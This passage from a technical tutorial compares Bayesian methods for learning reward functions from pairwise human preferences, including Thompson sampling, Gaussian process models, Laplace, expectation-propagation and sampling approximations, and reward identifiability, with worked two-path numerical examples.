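The inequality describes an ellipsoid around the estimate, narrow in the directions where the agent has made many comparisons. $S$ is an upper bound on the length of $r$ that the designer must know in advance, and the term containing it accounts for how the prior shrinks the estimate towards zero. $R$ bounds the noise, which must be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning roughly that large errors are no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Preference labels meet this condition because they are bounded. Novoseller and colleagues use $R \le 1$, but $R = \tfrac12$ is enough because the two possible labels are one unit apart. The first term grows at most like $\sqrt{d \log n}$.

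*Confidence* ellipsoids like this one were in use before anyone applied them to preferences. In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), the learner receives numerical payoffs. Instead of sampling, it searches the ellipsoid in each round for the reward vector and action that together give the highest predicted payoff, and takes that action. This optimism produces exploration because poorly understood actions have the highest best-case payoffs.

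An agent that acts on a random draw from the distribution also needs some of this optimism. If early answers happen to make the best option look bad and the distribution is too narrow, the agent will rarely draw a reward vector under which that option is worth trying again. Inflating the covariance keeps the probability of an optimistic draw above a fixed level. Without inflation, such draws become less likely as the number of features grows, according to *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026).

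Sources disagree somewhat about what the inflated distribution is. *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Novoseller, 2021), a doctoral thesis that extends the earlier paper, points out that the distribution is no longer proportional to a prior times a likelihood, so it isn't a posterior. The 2026 paper describes inflation as an ad hoc step in earlier proofs but gives it a statistical meaning. An agent gets the same distribution from a *tempered* posterior, in which it raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ below 1, so that each answer counts as a fraction of an answer. With $\sigma = 1$, inflation by $\beta$ corresponds to $\alpha = 1/\beta^2$, once the prior is adjusted to match.

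Whether an agent needs inflation depends on how accurate its model is. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) gives cases in which sampling without inflation fails because the agent has the wrong prior or the wrong noise distribution. It also argues that a factor of order $\sqrt d$ is necessary when the covariance is much wider in some directions than in others. Preference labels do not have Gaussian noise, so the warning is relevant. But $\sigma = 1$ overstates the noise in a label of $\pm\tfrac12$, so the uninflated distribution is already wider than the label noise warrants.

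In the two-path example, $\det M = 21$ after ten straight wins for A. With $\delta = 0.05$, $R = 1$ and $S = 1$, the formula gives $\beta \approx 4$. Inflation raises the standard deviation of the utility difference from 0.31 to 1.24, and the probability that a random draw ranks grass above gravel from 6% to 35%. In tempering terms, the agent gives each answer about a sixteenth of its full weight.

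Novoseller and colleagues found that $\beta$ led to too much exploration, so they left it out of their simulations and used $\mathcal N(\hat r, \sigma^2 M^{-1})$ with tuned values of $\sigma$ and $\lambda$. Their proofs therefore concern a wider distribution than their experiments, and good results from the narrower one are not evidence about the one with the guarantee. The tuned values of $\sigma$ were 0.5 for RiverSwim, 0.1 for randomly generated environments and 10 for the car. The standard deviation of a label of $\pm\tfrac12$ can't exceed 0.5, so in practice $\sigma$ controlled how much to explore rather than estimating the noise.

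### Why this is not exact Bayes

Even without $\beta$, the Gaussian only approximates the exact posterior. The calculation above treated the errors as Gaussian, but a label can take only two values. Its variance also changes with the utility difference $u$. It is $\tfrac14 - u^2$, which falls from 0.25 at a tie to 0.09 at $u = 0.4$ and zero at $u = \tfrac12$. Exact inference would therefore give the most weight to comparisons with large differences. The regression gives every answer the same weight, which with $\sigma = 1$ is at most a quarter of the label's inverse variance.

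The Gaussian prior causes a separate problem because it puts weight on reward differences of any size, while the linear link gives valid probabilities only for differences between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. In the two-path example, the prior standard deviation of $r_1 - r_2$ is 1.41, so 72% of the prior weight is on reward vectors for which the link gives a probability below 0 or above 1. After one win for A, 57% of the posterior weight is still on such vectors. Further wins for A don't fix this, because the estimated difference approaches $\tfrac12$ as the posterior narrows, and close to half of the weight stays above $\tfrac12$.

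The point estimate can break the limit too. In the mud example, two ordinary answers put the estimated utility of gravel 0.38 above that of mud. The utility difference between a trajectory of three gravel stretches and one of three mud stretches is then 1.14, so the model gives an invalid probability of 1.64 that the person will choose gravel. An agent can clip this to 1 and still rank the trajectories sensibly.

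The exact posterior under the linear link is

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(r)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tfrac12 + 2 y_i\, r^\top x_i\right).$$

Here the prior must be zero wherever a factor could become negative. Novoseller suggests a uniform distribution or a truncated Gaussian. With two paths, this posterior is simple enough to compare with the regression. Suppose every difference $u$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ is equally likely at first. After $n$ wins for A, the density of the choice probability $p = \tfrac12 + u$ is proportional to $p^n$ and has mean $(n+1)/(n+2)$.

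| Unanimous wins for A | Regression: predicted preference | Regression: standard deviation | Exact: predicted preference | Exact: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The regression's estimate jumps to a stronger preference than the exact posterior's, but with much more uncertainty. The wide prior barely shrinks the estimate, and the large $\sigma$ keeps the distribution wide. After ten wins, the probability that grass is better is 1 in 2,048 under the exact posterior and 6% under the regression.

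Setting $\sigma = \tfrac12$ and leaving $\lambda$ at 1 helps only for some data. If the ten answers split evenly, the regression's standard deviation becomes 0.15, close to the exact 0.14. If all ten favour A, it is still 0.15, but the exact value is 0.08. No single $\sigma$ fits both cases, because the regression's uncertainty does not depend on the answers.

The regression is still practical because it needs only a matrix inverse, while the exact posterior has no closed form when there are many features. Novoseller also notes, citing earlier work on bandits with numerical payoffs, that an agent that samples rewards can achieve low regret without a true posterior, using any distribution that narrows around the truth fast enough and keeps enough spread along the way. This supports using the regression for exploration but does not make its probabilities reliable, so a designer should not use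 this Gaussian to estimate how likely a policy is to be unsafe. More realistic models of the rater usually lose the closed form as well. Agnihotri and colleagues get approximate samples by adding random perturbations to the fitting problem and solving it again.

### Gaussian process regression on trajectory labels

The regression so far treats every state and action as unrelated to every other. If the car has never been in a certain position at a certain speed, the answers say nothing directly about the reward there, even if the agent knows a lot about neighbouring positions. A *Gaussian process* lets the agent generalise. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, and a *kernel* specifies the covariance between any two of those values. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

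$$k(s, s') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s - s'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s$ describes a state and action, for example by position, velocity and direction of acceleration. Points much closer together than the *lengthscale* $\ell$ have nearly equal rewards, and points much further apart are almost independent. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, list further advantages, among them that the utility need not be linear in the attributes of the options and that the model provides an estimate of its own uncertainty.

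Let $K$ be the $d \times d$ matrix of kernel values between all combinations of state and action, so that the prior is $r \sim \mathcal N(0, K)$. Novoseller and colleagues apply the regression to whole trajectories instead of differences. After $N$ comparisons they have $2N$ trajectories, whose visit counts form the rows of a matrix $Z$. If the agent could observe the total utilities with Gaussian noise, as $Zr + \varepsilon$, then the rewards and the totals would be jointly Gaussian. The covariance between them would be $K Z^\top$, and the totals themselves would have covariance $Z K Z^\top + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I$. The agent can't observe the totals, so it substitutes a label of $+\tfrac12$ for each winner and $-\tfrac12$ for each loser. Writing $y'$ for the list of $2N$ labels, the standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian gives

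$$\mu = K Z^\top\left(Z K Z^\top + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\right)^{-1} y',$$

$$\Sigma = K - K Z^\top\left(Z K Z^\top + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I\right)^{-1} Z K .$$

The factor $K Z^\top$ assigns credit by passing the evidence from each trajectory back to the states and actions it visited, and to similar ones it did not visit.

The most demanding step is inverting a $2N \times 2N$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $N^3$ and memory proportional to $N^2$. An ordinary computer can easily handle a thousand comparisons, but a hundred thousand would need a matrix with 40 billion entries, about 320 gigabytes. When there are fewer features than trajectories, an equivalent formula inverts a $d \times d$ matrix instead.

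Substituting labels for utilities is crude because a trajectory's label depends on its opponent, and a winner gets $+\tfrac12$ whether it beat an excellent trajectory or a terrible one. The two labels from one comparison are also opposites, although the model treats their errors as independent. In the two-path example with $K = I$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 1$, a single win for A gives an estimate of $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$ and a variance of $\tfrac12$ in every direction. The variance along $(1,1)$ has halved, even though the comparison contained no information about that direction. The estimated difference is $\tfrac12$, at which the person would be certain to choose A under the linear link, and it approaches 1 with more wins. The estimates can still rank trajectories, but the agent can't use the link to convert them to choice probabilities.

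Applying the same formulas to the differences avoids these problems. With one row $x_i$ and one label $y_i$ per comparison, the estimate is $(\tfrac16, -\tfrac16)$ again, the variance along $(1,1)$ stays at 1, and the matrix to invert is only $N \times N$. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe the general version of this idea. A Gaussian process prior on utility implies one on the difference between two options, because a difference is a linear function of the utilities. The covariance between the comparisons "$a$ or $b$" and "$a'$ or $b'$" is then

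$$k(a,a') - k(a,b') - k(b,a') + k(b,b'),$$

which they call a *preference kernel*. The binary labels remain a problem, and with a likelihood designed for preferences the posterior is no longer Gaussian.

The Gaussian process models often performed best in the simulations by Novoseller and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that generalising across states helped. For RiverSwim and the random environments, they set the lengthscale to zero, which makes $K$ diagonal and removes all generalisation. Only the car task used a positive lengthscale, for position and velocity but not for the action. They also tuned every model on nearly noiseless answers, where treating a winner's label as a measurement of its utility does the least harm.

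## Approximating the posterior under logistic and probit links

The posterior in the previous section has a closed form because the agent treats each answer as a measurement with Gaussian noise. With a logistic or probit link, the agent models the probability of each answer, which stays between 0 and 1 for every reward vector, but it then has to approximate the posterior or draw samples from it.

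### One peak but no formula

Order every pair so that $x_i$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. At temperature 1, the logistic link gives each observed answer the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-r^\top x_i})$. With a standard normal prior on the rewards, the posterior is

$$p(r \mid D) \propto e^{-\frac12 r^\top r}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-r^\top x_i}} .$$

Each logistic factor in the likelihood is an S-shaped curve. Multiplying a bell curve by it gives a lopsided curve whose mean and spread have no closed form. A Gaussian likelihood would avoid this problem, because every factor would be the exponential of a quadratic, and so would their product. With two rewards, the agent could approximate the mean and spread by summing over a grid with 100 points per reward, or 10,000 points in total. For the 12 rewards of RiverSwim, the same grid would need $10^{24}$ points.

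The posterior is *log-concave* and has a single peak. The negative logarithm of one logistic factor is $\log(1+e^{-u})$, where $u = r^\top x_i$, and its second derivative, $p(1-p)$, is always positive. The prior adds $\tfrac12 r^\top r$, which curves upwards in every direction. The sum therefore also curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, which is the posterior's peak. An agent that climbs towards higher probability reaches this peak wherever it starts.

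### The Laplace approximation

The *Laplace approximation* is a Gaussian with the same peak as the posterior and the same curvature there. Up to a constant, the log-posterior and its gradient are

$$\ell(r) = -\tfrac12 r^\top r - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-r^\top x_i}\right), \qquad \nabla \ell(r) = -r + \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\,x_i .$$

Each answer pushes the rewards towards the winner's features, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. Surprising answers push hard and expected ones hardly at all, while the prior pulls everything back towards zero. Differentiating again and changing the sign gives the curvature:

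$$G = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

To find the peak, the agent can start at $r = 0$ and repeat Newton's step,

$$r \leftarrow r + G^{-1}\nabla\ell(r),$$

recomputing the $p_i$ each time. Each step jumps to the top of the parabola that matches $\ell$ at the current point. If a step overshoots, the agent shortens it. At the peak $\hat r$ the gradient is zero, so the Taylor expansion to second order has no linear term:

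$$\ell(r) \approx \ell(\hat r) - \tfrac12 (r-\hat r)^\top G\,(r-\hat r).$$

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the approximate posterior $\mathcal N(\hat r, G^{-1})$, with $G$ evaluated at the peak.

The matrix $G$ has the same role as the precision matrix $M$ in the regression. However, it weights each comparison by its Fisher information, $p_i(1-p_i)$, so near-ties count most, as Stanford's course materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out.

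### The two paths again

Suppose the person prefers gravel (path A) to grass (path B) once, so that $x = (1,-1)$. By symmetry the peak has the form $(t,-t)$, and setting the gradient to zero gives $t = 1/(1+e^{2t})$. The solution is $t \approx 0.337$. Newton's method takes two steps to get there, from 0 to 0.3333 and then to 0.3374. The estimated utility difference is 0.675, the predicted preference for A is 0.66, and $p(1-p) \approx 0.224$. Then

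$$G \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.22 & -0.22 \\ -0.22 & 1.22 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance along $(1,-1)$ has fallen from 1 to about 0.69, and along $(1,1)$ it is still 1.

After the same answer, the regression predicted a preference of 0.83 and had a variance of $\tfrac13$ along $(1,-1)$. It appears to have learned much more because the two models measure utility on different scales. The regression's link had slope 1, while the logistic link has slope $\tfrac14$ at a tie, so near a tie the same change in utility changes the regression's choice probability four times as much. A standard normal prior is therefore much vaguer for the regression, and a single answer moves its prediction further. More generally, *DT-PBO* (2025), which fits decision trees to comparisons, states that under the probit link the fit depends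 on the noise variance and the prior variance only through their ratio.

If the regression uses slope $\tfrac14$ and a noise standard deviation of $\tfrac12$, the correct value for a label of $\pm\tfrac12$ at a tie, its estimate becomes $(\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$. The predicted preference and the variance along $(1,-1)$ are both 0.67. This estimate is the first Newton step, so the two methods nearly agree for a single answer.

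They diverge as answers accumulate because the Laplace uncertainty depends on what the person answered, while the regression uncertainty does not. Under the Laplace approximation, the standard deviation of $r_1 - r_2$ is 0.58 after a five-five split and 0.83 after ten straight wins. After the ten wins, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on gravel being better, but how much better remains very uncertain because the link function saturates.

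### The Gaussian process preference model

In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) combined the Laplace approximation with a Gaussian process prior. Each option $a$ has a latent utility $f(a)$, and the likelihood uses Thurstone's probit link, which assumes that each utility is perceived with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$.

Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the $n$ distinct options in the data. The agent finds the most probable utilities by minimising

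$$-\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\Phi(z_k) + \tfrac12 f^\top K^{-1} f, \qquad z_k = \frac{f(\text{winner}_k)-f(\text{loser}_k)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma} .$$

Chu and Ghahramani proved that this function is also convex, so the probit posterior has a single peak. The approximate covariance is $(K^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the first term at the peak. They also use this approximation to estimate the *evidence*, the total probability of the answers under the model, and choose the kernel width and noise level that maximize it.

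To predict a new comparison, the agent should average over all the utilities that remain plausible instead of using only the most probable ones. With the probit link this average has a simple form. The person chooses $a$ when the utility difference plus their own error is positive. Both are Gaussian under the approximation, so their variances add:

$$P(a \succ b \mid D) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+\Sigma_{aa}+\Sigma_{bb}-2\Sigma_{ab}}}\right),$$

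where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the two utilities given the data. Suppose the estimated difference is 1 and the rater's noise has variance $2\sigma^2 = 1$. If the agent knows the difference exactly, it predicts $a$ with probability 0.84. If the difference has a posterior variance of 3, the prediction falls to 0.69. The logistic link needs a numerical integral at this point, which is easy because it has only one dimension. In the two-path example, averaging lowers the prediction from 0.66 to 0.63. The exact posterior gives 0.64.

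The model generalises to options that the person has never judged. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulate someone choosing between room temperatures from 10 to 25°C. The first 19 comparisons included two wrong answers, and none involved 18°C. A probit model fitted to them did not clearly favour either 18 or 20°C. After 40 comparisons, it correctly gave a probability close to 1 that the person preferred 20°C.

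Chu and Ghahramani compared their method with a support vector machine, a standard non-Bayesian classifier, on five datasets with 100 to 1,000 training pairs each. Their method had a lower average error on all five, significantly so on three. On a dataset of computer performance, it got 12.1% of new pairs wrong, while the support vector machine got 15.3% wrong. They derived the preferences from known numerical values without adding errors, so the results are evidence that the method generalises well, but they don't show how well it copes with careless raters.

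The slowest computation takes time proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of distinct options, regardless of the number of comparisons. In a test with 201 documents, the running time hardly changed as the number of comparisons grew from 100 to 1,000. An agent that generates two new trajectories for every question loses this advantage.

The likelihood also assumes that a person's errors are independent across comparisons. Someone who misjudges an option may repeat the error in every comparison with that option. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 80 comparisons of this kind. The standard probit model fitted the noise as real structure in the utility and was too confident about it. Giving each option its own noise variable, shared by all its comparisons, fixed the problem.

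### Where the peak misleads

The Laplace approximation uses only the shape of the posterior at its peak. This works well when the posterior is roughly symmetric, but unanimous answers make the posterior lopsided. If A has won every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the utility difference grows, and only the prior stops the estimate from going to infinity. The posterior then falls steeply towards a difference of zero and has a long tail towards large differences, which gets longer as the prior gets weaker.

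The next table compares the Laplace approximation with the exact logistic posterior, computed by numerical integration. It lists the utility difference $r_1 - r_2$ as mean ± standard deviation.

| Prior standard deviation of each reward | Wins for A | Difference: Laplace | Difference: exact | Chance that B is better: Laplace | Chance that B is better: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 ± 1.18 | 0.73 ± 1.21 | 28% | 27% |
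| 1 | 10 | 2.13 ± 0.83 | 2.30 ± 0.86 | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 1 | 3.9 ± 6.4 | 11.2 ± 8.6 | 27% | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.8 ± 5.4 | 13.1 ± 8.1 | 14% | 0.001% |

With the standard normal prior, the approximation is good after one answer and acceptable after ten, except in the tail. With the weak prior it fails badly, because the peak is close to the steep side of the posterior and a symmetric curve centred there puts a lot of weight on the wrong side of zero. After gravel had won ten comparisons in a row, an agent acting on random draws from this curve would still take the grass path about one time in seven.

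The extreme confidence of the exact posterior in the last row should also make a designer question the prior. A standard deviation of 10 is a strong assumption, although it looks uninformative. It puts 78% of the prior weight on utility differences so large that the person would choose the better path at least 98% of the time, which makes even one answer strong evidence.

More comparisons usually make the approximation more accurate, provided each option wins some of them. These results bound the utility difference from above and below, which makes the posterior more symmetric. The approximation is therefore least reliable early on, when the agent has few comparisons relative to the number of rewards it is estimating. An exploring agent also relies most on its uncertainty estimates at this stage.

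### Expectation propagation and variational bounds

Two other methods also produce a Gaussian but choose it differently. *Expectation propagation* replaces each factor of the likelihood with a Gaussian-shaped stand-in. The agent removes one stand-in, puts the true factor back, and computes the mean and variance of the result, which takes a one-dimensional integral. It then adjusts the stand-in so that the approximation has that mean and variance. It cycles through the answers until the stand-ins stop changing. With a single comparison, the mean and variance are exact. Each pass is slower than a Newton step because the agent treats the answers one by one, and convergence is not guaranteed in general.

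A *variational bound* replaces each logistic factor with a Gaussian-shaped curve that never rises above it. For any number $\xi$,

$$\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} \;\ge\; \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\xi}} + \frac{u-\xi}{2} - \frac{\tanh(\xi/2)}{4\xi}\left(u^2-\xi^2\right).$$

The right-hand side is quadratic in $u$, so with every $\xi_i$ fixed the posterior is Gaussian and the agent can compute it by weighted regression. The agent then sets each $\xi_i^2$ to the average of $(r^\top x_i)^2$ under that Gaussian, which makes the bound as tight as possible, and repeats both steps. The method needs no numerical integrals, but the Gaussian tends to be too narrow.

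For ten straight wins under the standard normal prior, the methods give the following results.

| Method | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.30 | 0.86 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Laplace | 2.13 | 0.83 | 1 in 190 |
| Expectation propagation | 2.30 | 0.84 | 1 in 330 |
| Variational bound | 2.19 | 0.66 | 1 in 2,100 |

Expectation propagation gets the mean right and the standard deviation nearly right, but it overstates the probability that grass is better by a factor of almost four. The posterior is skewed, and no Gaussian can match the mean, standard deviation and tail of a skewed distribution all at once.

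### The exact probit posterior

For the probit link, the posterior belongs to a known family. Its formula comes from a device that Albert and Chib introduced in 1993, which adds the person's perceived utility differences to the model as unknowns. For each comparison, let

$$w_i = r^\top x_i + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \mathcal N(0, s^2), \qquad s = \sqrt2\,\sigma .$$

Since $x_i$ is the winner's features minus the loser's, the person's answer is equivalent to $w_i > 0$. Before the answers, $r$ and the $w_i$ are jointly Gaussian. The posterior is this Gaussian restricted to the region where every $w_i$ is positive.

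For one comparison, this gives $r_1 - r_2$ a bell curve multiplied by an S-curve,

$$p(u \mid D) = 2\,\mathcal N(u;\,0,\,2)\,\Phi(u/s),$$

which statisticians call a skew-normal distribution. Benavoli and colleagues (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, proved the general result. With a Gaussian process prior and a probit likelihood, the posterior is a *skew Gaussian process*, in which the utilities at any finite set of options follow a skew version of the Gaussian distribution. In their experiments the skewness reached −1.3, where a symmetric distribution has 0 and half a bell curve has about 1 in absolute value. In an example with seven comparisons, the Laplace approximation underestimated both the mean and the spread of the utility.

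This formula still contains an integral over as many dimensions as there are comparisons, so in practice the agent draws samples. If the rows of $X$ are the feature differences and the prior on $r$ is standard normal, each draw has two parts:

$$w \sim \mathcal N\!\left(0,\; XX^\top + s^2 I\right) \text{ restricted to } w > 0, \qquad r = X^\top\!\left(XX^\top + s^2 I\right)^{-1} w + r_0 .$$

Here $r_0$ is a Gaussian draw with mean zero and the covariance that remains after regressing on $w$. The second formula is the regression from the previous section, with the perceived differences replacing the labels $\pm\tfrac12$. All the skewness comes from the restriction on $w$.

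### Sampling

The hard part is drawing the restricted vector $w$, which calls for *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that produces a sequence of dependent samples whose long-run distribution is the posterior. *Gibbs sampling* updates one $w_i$ at a time, drawing it from its Gaussian distribution given the others, cut off at zero. *Linear elliptical slice sampling*, which Benavoli and Azzimonti prefer, moves the whole vector at once. It draws a second vector from the unrestricted Gaussian and forms an ellipse through that vector and the current one. It then finds the arcs that satisfy every inequality and picks a random point on them, so it never rejects a sample.

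Albert and Chib's original scheme alternates between sampling $w$ and sampling $r$. Given $r$, each $w_i$ is drawn independently from a Gaussian truncated at zero. Given $w$, $r$ has the usual regression posterior. The covariance of this posterior is the same at every iteration, so the agent needs only one matrix inversion.

The logistic link allows a similar scheme, which Polson, Scott and Windle published in 2013. It relies on the identity

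$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} = \tfrac12\, e^{u/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega u^2/2}\, p(\omega)\, d\omega ,$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the density of a *Pólya-Gamma* variable. With $\omega$ fixed, the factor is the exponential of a quadratic in $u$, so the rewards are again Gaussian:

$$r \mid \omega, D \sim \mathcal N\!\left(V\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12 x_i,\; V\right), \qquad V = \left(I + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i x_i x_i^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

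The agent alternates between drawing $r$ from this Gaussian and drawing each $\omega_i$ from a Pólya-Gamma distribution that depends on $r^\top x_i$. The formula has the same labels of $\tfrac12$ as the linear regression, but gives each answer a random weight. The variational bound is similar, but fixes each weight at the mean of a Pólya-Gamma variable at $\xi_i$. The sampler is slower than its probit counterpart because $V$ changes in every round.

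All these schemes become as accurate as the agent needs with enough samples, but the number required depends on what the agent is estimating. A few hundred independent draws give a good estimate of the mean, while estimating a probability of 1 in 1,200 takes many thousands.

### Measured comparisons

Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation with long sampling runs and found expectation propagation better. Preference learning with a probit link takes the same form as their classification problem once the agent models utility differences with a preference kernel.

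Takeno and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, repeated the exercise for preferences. The Laplace estimate could lie far from the true posterior mean. Expectation propagation estimated the means well but gave inaccurate probabilities for which option would win a comparison, much as in the ten-win example. This error matters if an agent chooses questions by how uncertain their answers are. In their timings, Gibbs sampling took 0.54 seconds and linear elliptical slice sampling took 1.61 seconds.

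Benavoli and colleagues tested whether the better posterior leads to better decisions. On six benchmark problems, where an algorithm searches for the best option through pairwise comparisons, the skew Gaussian process outperformed the Laplace approximation. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) reports an advantage over both Laplace and expectation propagation in similar tasks. Both papers come from the group that developed the method.

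Benavoli and colleagues report that their method also ran faster than the Laplace approximation, while Takeno and colleagues warn that sampling can still be a bottleneck. Implementation details probably explain part of this difference. The agent also has to choose the kernel width, and Benavoli and Azzimonti use the Laplace approximation for that step even when they sample the utilities.

Laplace remains common in recent work. *DT-PBO* uses it because it is computationally simple. Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, use it with Chu and Ghahramani's model to match a user to a suitable language model from a few comparisons of responses. Laplace is also the easiest of these methods to extend to neural reward models, where an agent can apply it to the last layer alone. But for a small problem with few or one-sided answers, Gibbs sampling is worth the extra half second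 because it avoids errors as large as those in the weak-prior example.

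## What comparisons cannot determine, and what a wrong link adds

A better sampler brings the agent closer to the exact posterior for its model, but two problems remain even with an exact posterior and unlimited answers. Some changes to the reward don't affect any answer, and the agent's model of how people answer may be wrong.

For a given kind of comparison, two reward functions are equivalent if they give the same choice probability for every pair the agent can ask about. Unlimited answers reveal those probabilities exactly, but they narrow the reward down only to a set of equivalent functions. *Identifiability* concerns how large this set is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats the data as good enough for a purpose, such as computing an optimal policy, if every reward function in the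 set gives the same result.

### Changes that cancel out

The answers depend on the reward only through $r^\top x / c$, the utility difference divided by the temperature. Adding a constant $k$ to every option's utility leaves this difference unchanged, because $(u_2 + k) - (u_1 + k) = u_2 - u_1$. For a language model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since people compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore do not determine whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another.

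Doubling both $r$ and $c$ also leaves every probability unchanged. For this reason, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, mostly leave out the temperature. Leaving it out amounts to measuring utility in units of the person's noise. The choice of units does not affect which policy is best unless the agent adds the learned reward to something with units of its own, such as a known penalty for energy use.

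Comparisons give no information about the reward for a feature if both trajectories in every pair contain the same amount of it. More generally, they give no information about the reward along a direction $v$ if $v^\top x_i = 0$ for every comparison, because then $(r + tv)^\top x_i = r^\top x_i$ for any $t$. In the regression, $Mv = \lambda v$, so the variance along $v$ stays at its prior value, $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The logistic and probit posteriors also keep the prior variance along $v$ if the prior has independent components with equal variances, since the likelihood is constant along $v$.

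### The all-ones direction

Visit counts always have an invisible direction when all trajectories are equally long. If each trajectory lasts $h$ steps, its counts add up to $h$, so the entries of the feature difference $x$ add up to $h - h = 0$. Every $x$ is therefore orthogonal to the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. This is why the variance along $(1,1)$ never changed in the example of the gravel and grass paths.

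This gap is harmless when every trajectory has the same number of steps, $h$. Adding $k$ to every reward then adds $kh$ to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the best. But if a run can end early, the same change adds $k$ for each step the run lasts, which favours long runs when $k$ is positive. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid world where each step has a reward of $-1$ until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth $+1$, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot distinguish the two reward functions. In their episodic grid worlds, the usual summed-reward model performed catastrophically until they added a stopgap fix. They suspect this problem is partly why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

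Comparing runs of different lengths can reveal a constant added to every step's reward, which comparing runs of equal length cannot. The car task that Novoseller and colleagues used is an extreme case because its reward is −1 for every step, so the true reward vector lies entirely along the all-ones direction. If every episode had lasted the full 500 steps, every comparison would have been a tie. The agent could learn only because an episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill.

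Novoseller and colleagues assume a fixed number of steps and state that, with high probability, the sampled rewards converge to the true rewards. Taken literally, this cannot hold along the all-ones direction. The samples have covariance $\beta^2 M^{-1}$, and along that direction $M$ stays at $\lambda$ while the inflation factor $\beta$ grows, so the samples spread out over time instead of converging.

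Their appendix sets such directions aside. It defines a direction as irrelevant if, used as a reward vector, it would give every policy the same expected total. The all-ones vector is one example. Another is a vector that rewards only one state, when the dynamics make every policy visit that state equally often on average. A lemma shows that removing the irrelevant part of a sampled reward hardly affects the value of the resulting policy, once the agent's estimate of the dynamics is accurate enough. (Before that, the agent may wrongly believe that it can avoid the state.) The rest of the proof assumes that this part has been removed, so the convergence claim holds for the projected rewards and not for the rewards the algorithm draws. This is enough to prove that the sampled policies converge to the best one, but a designer who reads individual rewards from a sample will get an arbitrary constant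 in each one.

### Why a few mistakes help

A person who never makes a mistake, as the step link assumes, reveals the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them. Knox and colleagues show that the order is sometimes not enough to identify the best action. In their example, the choice is between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning $w$ or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if $w$ is more than 10. But a person who compares outcomes without error prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so no number of these comparisons can determine which action is best.

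With logistic noise, the agent can infer the missing sizes from how often the person makes mistakes. At temperature 10 and $w = 11$, the person chooses the win over the safe result 75.0% of the time and the safe result over the loss 73.1% of the time. The log-odds are 1.1 and 1.0, so the win is 1.1 times as far above the safe result in utility as the loss is below it. The agent can work this out without knowing the temperature, but it needs about 4,000 answers to each question to separate the two percentages by two standard errors. The inference also depends on the noise being logistic, since another link would convert the same percentages into different utilities.

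### What comparisons of trajectories determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of trajectory comparison leave undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data and a known discount factor $\gamma$. In their model, the reward $R(s,a,s')$ can depend on the state, the action and the next state $s'$. The noisy comparisons follow the logistic link with a known temperature.

| What the person compares | What remains undetermined |
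|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, with noise | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories from starting states, with noise | Potential shaping; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Fragments of any length, without noise | Scale and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero |
| Whole trajectories from starting states, without noise | At least potential shaping, scale and rewards of unreachable transitions |
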